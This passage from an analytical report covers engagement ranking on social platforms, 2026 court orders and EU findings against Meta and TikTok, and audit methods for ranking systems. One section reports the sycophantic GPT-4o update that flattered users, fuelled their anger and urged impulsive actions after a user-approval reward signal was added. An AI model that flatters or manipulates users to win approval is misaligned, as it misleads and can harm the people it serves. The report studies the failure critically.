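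Both cases concerned features, not the ranking, and neither account describes managers overruling a numerical limit on harm. If Volichenko is right, engagement was the guardrail, because a well-being feature that threatened to lower it could not launch. Fortune's (2026) coverage of Zuckerberg's testimony reports that other documents from the trials show goals for daily time on Instagram of 40 minutes in 2023 and 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that Instagram had moved away from such targets to focus on usefulness.

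A company can check whether managers respect its guardrails by logging every decision in which engagement and a guardrail conflicted, and counting how often managers chose each. The log has to include protective features that managers refused to test, because those features have no experiment results. Launch records alone would not have revealed the argument over Take a Break.

Some exceptions to a guardrail are justified, for instance when a faulty survey caused the apparent harm. The company should still require a named person to give written reasons for each exception and set an expiry date. Someone who is not accountable for a fall in engagement should make the final decision. An outsider can check the record of exceptions. *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Meta's proposed settlement would have an independent auditor monitor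 compliance with its terms for ten years.

### GPT-4o and the approving users

A chatbot update shows how several of these failures can combine. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

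OpenAI trains such models on several weighted reward signals, much as a ranking score combines several predictions. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This effect would not have shown up in a budget that only added up the separately measured effects of each change, so a platform should also test its changes in combination.

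Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

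The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early.

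Asking a feed's users for feedback does not guarantee a good proxy. A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgment, closer to a survey answer than to watch time, and it still favoured agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A feed ranked by immediate approval could reward flattering or one-sided posts in the same way, which is a reason to ask some users again days later.

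The comparison is limited because ChatGPT writes its own replies, so the case doesn't show how creators adapt to a ranking. OpenAI could also restore the old model within a day, whereas people who follow new accounts because of a ranking keep seeing those accounts after the platform switches the ranking off. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how many users the update harmed, and it was published too early to show whether the new launch rules work.

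One correct warning does not prove that testers' impressions are reliable. Companies rarely publish reports on launches that testers disliked but users were fine with. A platform can find out how far to trust its testers by recording their doubts before every launch and later comparing them with its holdout results.

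## What courts and regulators require, and what an auditor should check

A platform can log its testers' doubts and its managers' exceptions voluntarily. In 2026, American courts and the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, began to specify changes they wanted platforms to make. The table groups the main changes by remedy and gives their status at the end of November 2026.

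| Case | Measure | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, TikTok | Stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on explicit preferences | New objective | Preliminary finding |
| EU, Meta | Make the ranking "less engagement-oriented" | New objective | Preliminary finding |
| EU, TikTok and Meta | Effective screen-time breaks | Shutdown: brief interruptions to the service | Preliminary finding |
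| New Mexico, Meta | At most 90 hours a month for under-18s | Shutdown: closing the service to minors who reach the limit | Court order, which Meta is challenging |
| American states, Meta | Two hours a day for under-18s, and none between midnight and six | Shutdown: closing the service to minors for part of the day, unless a parent objects | Agreed court order |
| American states, Meta | Option of a chronological feed for under-18s | Shutdown: switching off personalised ranking for those who ask | Agreed court order |
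| American states, Meta | Hidden like counts and muted notifications | None of the three, since neither affects the ranking | Agreed court order |

None of these measures is a guardrail metric, because none limits how much harm a change to the ranking may do. The closest is Meta's promise, reported in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), to answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Meta could keep that promise even if a change to the ranking showed teenagers more harmful posts.

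### The European duty to assess and reduce risk

The Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms two duties that affect ranking. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services create, including how the recommender's design influences those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that repeated exposure can do harm even when every video complies with the platform's rules. A platform can therefore breach both duties even if it shows no forbidden videos.

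In a preliminary finding on addictive design in February, the European Commission said that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it made a similar criticism of Meta, adding that the company ignored how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Platforms can calculate night-time use and app openings from their own logs, so a risk assessment that omits them leaves out some of the evidence that is easiest to obtain.

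On 6 November the Commission issued a further finding against TikTok over "rabbit holes", in which a feed fills with videos about sadness, isolation or body image. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the Commission objects that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed do not reduce repetition enough, and that tapping "not interested" may change little because the ranking gives more weight to viewing time.

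TikTok's risk report for 2025 shows why an outsider would struggle to judge those safeguards. TikTok uses what it calls dispersion models to avoid showing a series of similar videos on certain themes. As Isola notes, TikTok does not say how much repetition it tolerates, only that it adjusts its tolerance "based on the latest information". Even a stated limit might allow a lot of repetition. If TikTok permitted three videos on one theme in any ten, someone who watched 200 videos a day could see 60 about body image within that limit.

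TikTok rated the risk from excessive use, repetition and similar problems as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Isola objects that TikTok based the lower rating partly on removals of rule-breaking videos about self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion acts on videos that TikTok allows, so removals cannot show whether it works. TikTok also judged its user tools by how many people adopted them, which does not measure whether the tools work.

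TikTok rejects all of this. It told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, that the February findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". In November it told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform is built, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. It also said it gives users direct control over what they see. Its risk report offers little evidence either way, because it gives few details of what people see after they first watch a sensitive video.

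After a preliminary finding, the company can inspect the Commission's file and reply, and a board of national regulators gives its view. The Commission may then decide that the company broke the law and fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Isola told Stokel-Walker that in earlier cases the process had taken a year or more. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding against Meta "contestable".

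Some cases end in an agreement. In late November the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding, giving the company four months to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The case over addictive design remains open, and Meta disputes it, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports. Anyone can check the two-click promise by counting, but if Meta promised to make its ranking "less engagement-oriented", nobody could check that until Meta and the Commission agreed on how to measure it.

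### What it would mean to disable viewing time

The Commission's most specific suggestion is that TikTok disable viewing time as a signal. But a recommender can use viewing time as evidence of what a person likes, as an outcome that the ranking score rewards, or as the metric that teams use to decide what to launch. If TikTok stopped using it as evidence but still rewarded predicted watch time, the model would predict watch time from other behaviour that goes with long viewing. If TikTok removed viewing time from the ranking but its teams still launched whatever raised time spent in tests, the feed would gradually go back to holding people for longer. An auditor should check all three uses and look for substitutes, such as a record of whether someone swiped away within three seconds, which is a cruder measure of viewing time.

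Outsiders could test the result with pairs of new accounts that behave identically, except that one of each pair lingers on videos about despair. Jamie and colleagues' audit found a wide gap between such accounts. That gap should nearly disappear if TikTok stopped counting viewing time. The test would not cover people who like or search for such videos. A ranking that relied more on explicit preferences might show those people even more of them, so TikTok would still need to limit repetition.

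### What American courts have ordered

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed a young woman's mental health. It set damages of $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta's $17B settlement*, and Meta is appealing. The verdict concerns one person, so it does not settle whether engagement ranking harms young people's mental health in general. The damages do not specify a new design, but thousands of similar claims give the companies a financial reason to find one.

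New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid came closer to addressing the ranking itself on 6 August, when he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even where this damages teenagers' health and safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* reports that he compared Meta to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. In March, a jury had already ordered Meta to pay $375 million.

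Biedscheid nevertheless did not order changes to the ranking, infinite scroll or autoplay. He cited the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users publish. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he instead ordered Meta to stop notifications to minors overnight and on schooldays, hide like counts on minors' posts, limit minors to 90 hours a month, and file public compliance reports twice a year. Meta says it will appeal.

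The order therefore limits how long minors are exposed to the ranking, but the ranking can still pursue the aim the judge condemned. The monthly limit averages three hours a day. If Meta counted only by the month, a teenager could spend nine hours a day on its apps for ten days before reaching the limit, and could lose the sleep that a time limit ought to protect.

### Meta's settlement with the states

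On 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, eight days after a federal trial began in California. The states had sued over Meta's design and public statements, not over users' posts, which Section 230 would have covered. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement the same day, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta has until late February 2027 to change its products, so it is too early to judge the effects.

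The two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram together. Meta must also impose pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026). If rivals accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the overnight block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta (2026) says that about 30 per cent of its payment, or $5.3 billion, depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting such limits and paying matching sums. Linking the companies makes sense if teenagers who run out of time on one app open another.

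According to EPIC, a privacy group, teenagers get the chronological feed only if they or a parent choose it. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University, quoted in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), calls the provision "a major missed opportunity" because few people change their defaults and the option applies only to the home feed. Hardly any of TikTok's European users choose its unpersonalised feed, which supports her point about defaults. She would have preferred a ranking based on topics and people that users select.

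Most teenagers will therefore keep the personalised ranking. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that the settlement changes the features of Meta's platforms but not the business behind them, which sells young people's attention to advertisers. The two-hour limit weakens the incentive to increase time spent, because no ranking can keep teenagers on a platform after they are locked out. But a team that raised teenagers' use from 40 to 90 minutes a day would still count that as a success.

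An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor can examine Meta's staff, systems and raw data and can take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit organisation, expects that the states will have to keep the full reports confidential. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) says that the public will get summaries. EPIC says the auditing will last five years.

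According to JURIST, the auditor can access only material that is not legally privileged. This limit could matter a good deal, because a Meta lawyer once told staff to remove figures about teenagers' exposure to self-harm content from a presentation. The judge raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. An audit agreement should list experiment results, survey answers and exposure figures as open to the auditor, regardless of who else in the company has handled them.

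Oregon's attorney general says that the auditor and the states will also check whether the changes work as intended. Two researchers interviewed in KMUW's *Lights out, Instagram off?* also want this checked, and one of them, Mitch Prinstein, warns that teenagers may find ways around the limits. A good evaluation would need a comparison group, which won't exist once the rules cover every teenager in the participating states. Until the February deadline, Meta could create one by introducing the limits for a random half of teenagers some weeks before the rest and asking both halves about sleep and mood.

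### Free speech

*The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (Kosseff, 2026) contains the most developed objection to the settlement. Kosseff calls the settlement jawboning, which is when a government presses a company to restrict speech that the government could not restrict itself. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to include in its feed. A federal appeals court has also blocked a California rule on like counts much like the one Meta accepted. Kosseff adds that checking ages requires collecting information about adults too, which threatens anonymous speech, and that limits on posts about drugs or eating disorders could hide helpful information as well as harmful information.

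Defenders of the settlement reply that Meta agreed to its terms. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology shares some of Kosseff's worries, but tells Jackson that Meta's agreement largely closes the constitutional questions about the settlement. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, goes further and tells Bansal and Hendrix that Meta has admitted that the law can regulate its design by asking the court to approve the terms.

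Hinkle's inference is weak, because a company can accept terms it considers unlawful to avoid a larger loss. Meta had warned of liability of up to $1.4 trillion, which is why Kosseff doubts that it agreed freely. Kosseff's stronger point is that Meta cannot give up its users' rights on their behalf. This objection is strongest against the content rules and the age checks, which affect what people may read and whether they can remain anonymous. It is much weaker against muting notifications during lessons, since the messages are still there afterwards. The time limits fall in between, because they stop teenagers from reading or posting anything, but only for part of the day and only if their parents leave the limits in place.

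California has tried to regulate ranking by statute with SB 976, which restricts personalised feeds for minors. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) asks a federal court to stop the state from applying those restrictions to the company. Meta sued in its own name because the appeals court had ruled that such a challenge required Meta itself to take part. Jackson, who compared the settlement's terms with similar state laws in September, found that challenges had produced mixed results, with some still pending. If Meta loses, other states will have a model for regulating ranking directly, but if it wins, they will have to rely more on settlements and on rules that don't govern which posts are shown.

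Requiring companies to measure and disclose harm is one way to avoid legal objections to regulating what they recommend. A company still decides what to show and in what order, but it has to report how those choices affect users. This approach still carries legal risk, because companies may also object to compelled disclosure.

### What platforms should publish

Moehring and colleagues, an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, propose the fullest set of disclosures. Platforms would publish the input data and weights behind their rankings, the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge product teams. They would also release samples of the public posts that spread furthest, the posts that draw the most engagement, and the posts people see in a typical session. The third sample matters because the most popular posts may look nothing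 like what an ordinary person sees.

The proposals would also require every platform to continuously run holdouts lasting at least 12 months, submit them to an independent audit and publish the combined results. Platforms would have to measure and disclose the total harm to groups at particular risk. If a platform knows too little about what serves minors in the long term, it would have to give them an unpersonalised feed by default. That is stricter than Meta's settlement, under which the teenager or parent has to ask for one.

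Publishing all this would let outsiders compare platforms and notice when a company changed its aims. But only someone with access to the company's systems can confirm that it uses the weights it publishes. Some details should be shared only with the auditor, such as the exact boundary of a classifier that creators would try to evade.

### An auditor's checklist

The checklist applies whether the auditor works for a court, a regulator or the company's own board.

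| Item | What to obtain | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights | The values in use, with the predictions for a sample of real feeds | The stated weights do not reproduce the order users saw |
| Success metrics | Team targets, and the metric that decided each launch in the past year | The company announces a new objective but still rewards time spent |
| Guardrails and margins | The plan for each test, with the date it was fixed | Margins set after the results, or "no significant harm" offered as proof of safety |
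| Holdout results | Survey answers, exposure and retention after 12 months | The holdout shows much more harm than the launch tests added together |
| Subgroup results | Separate figures for ages 13 to 15, ages 16 to 17 and the most exposed 1 per cent | Only averages, or small groups described as "unaffected" when the test could not have detected harm |
| Log of overrides | Every launch that failed a guardrail, and every protective feature that managers refused | No entries, or exceptions with no named person and no expiry date |

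To verify the weights, the auditor can take a thousand logged feeds and the model's predictions for every candidate, recalculate the scores, and compare the resulting order with what users saw. The two should match after allowing for advertisements and re-ranking. The auditor can then remove one term at a time, such as predicted watch time, to see how much each affects the order.

An auditor can use a company's launch decisions to check which metric it actually pursues. Suppose that in one year, 20 tested changes improved survey answers but reduced time spent, and another 20 increased time spent but worsened survey answers by no more than the allowed margin. If the company launched 2 of the first group and 17 of the second, this suggests it is still pursuing time spent, whatever its published objective. The auditor should first read the reasons for each decision, because the company may have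 rejected some changes for other reasons.

The auditor should sample launches from the record of software changes that went live, because a list of experiments would omit any change that skipped testing. If 5 per cent of launches had hidden overrides, a random sample of 60 would have about a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence, the auditor would need a sample of about 300.

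The accuracy of subgroup figures depends on how well the platform knows who belongs to each group. Under the settlement, recorded use after midnight by known teenagers should fall sharply on the first night, because their accounts will stop working at that hour. But some of them may have second accounts with an adult's birth date, which this figure would miss. The Daily Journal reports that outsiders will test Meta's age-detection system every year, and the auditor should use the results to estimate how many minors it misses. An anonymous survey in schools could show how many pupils still use the apps at night, on any account.
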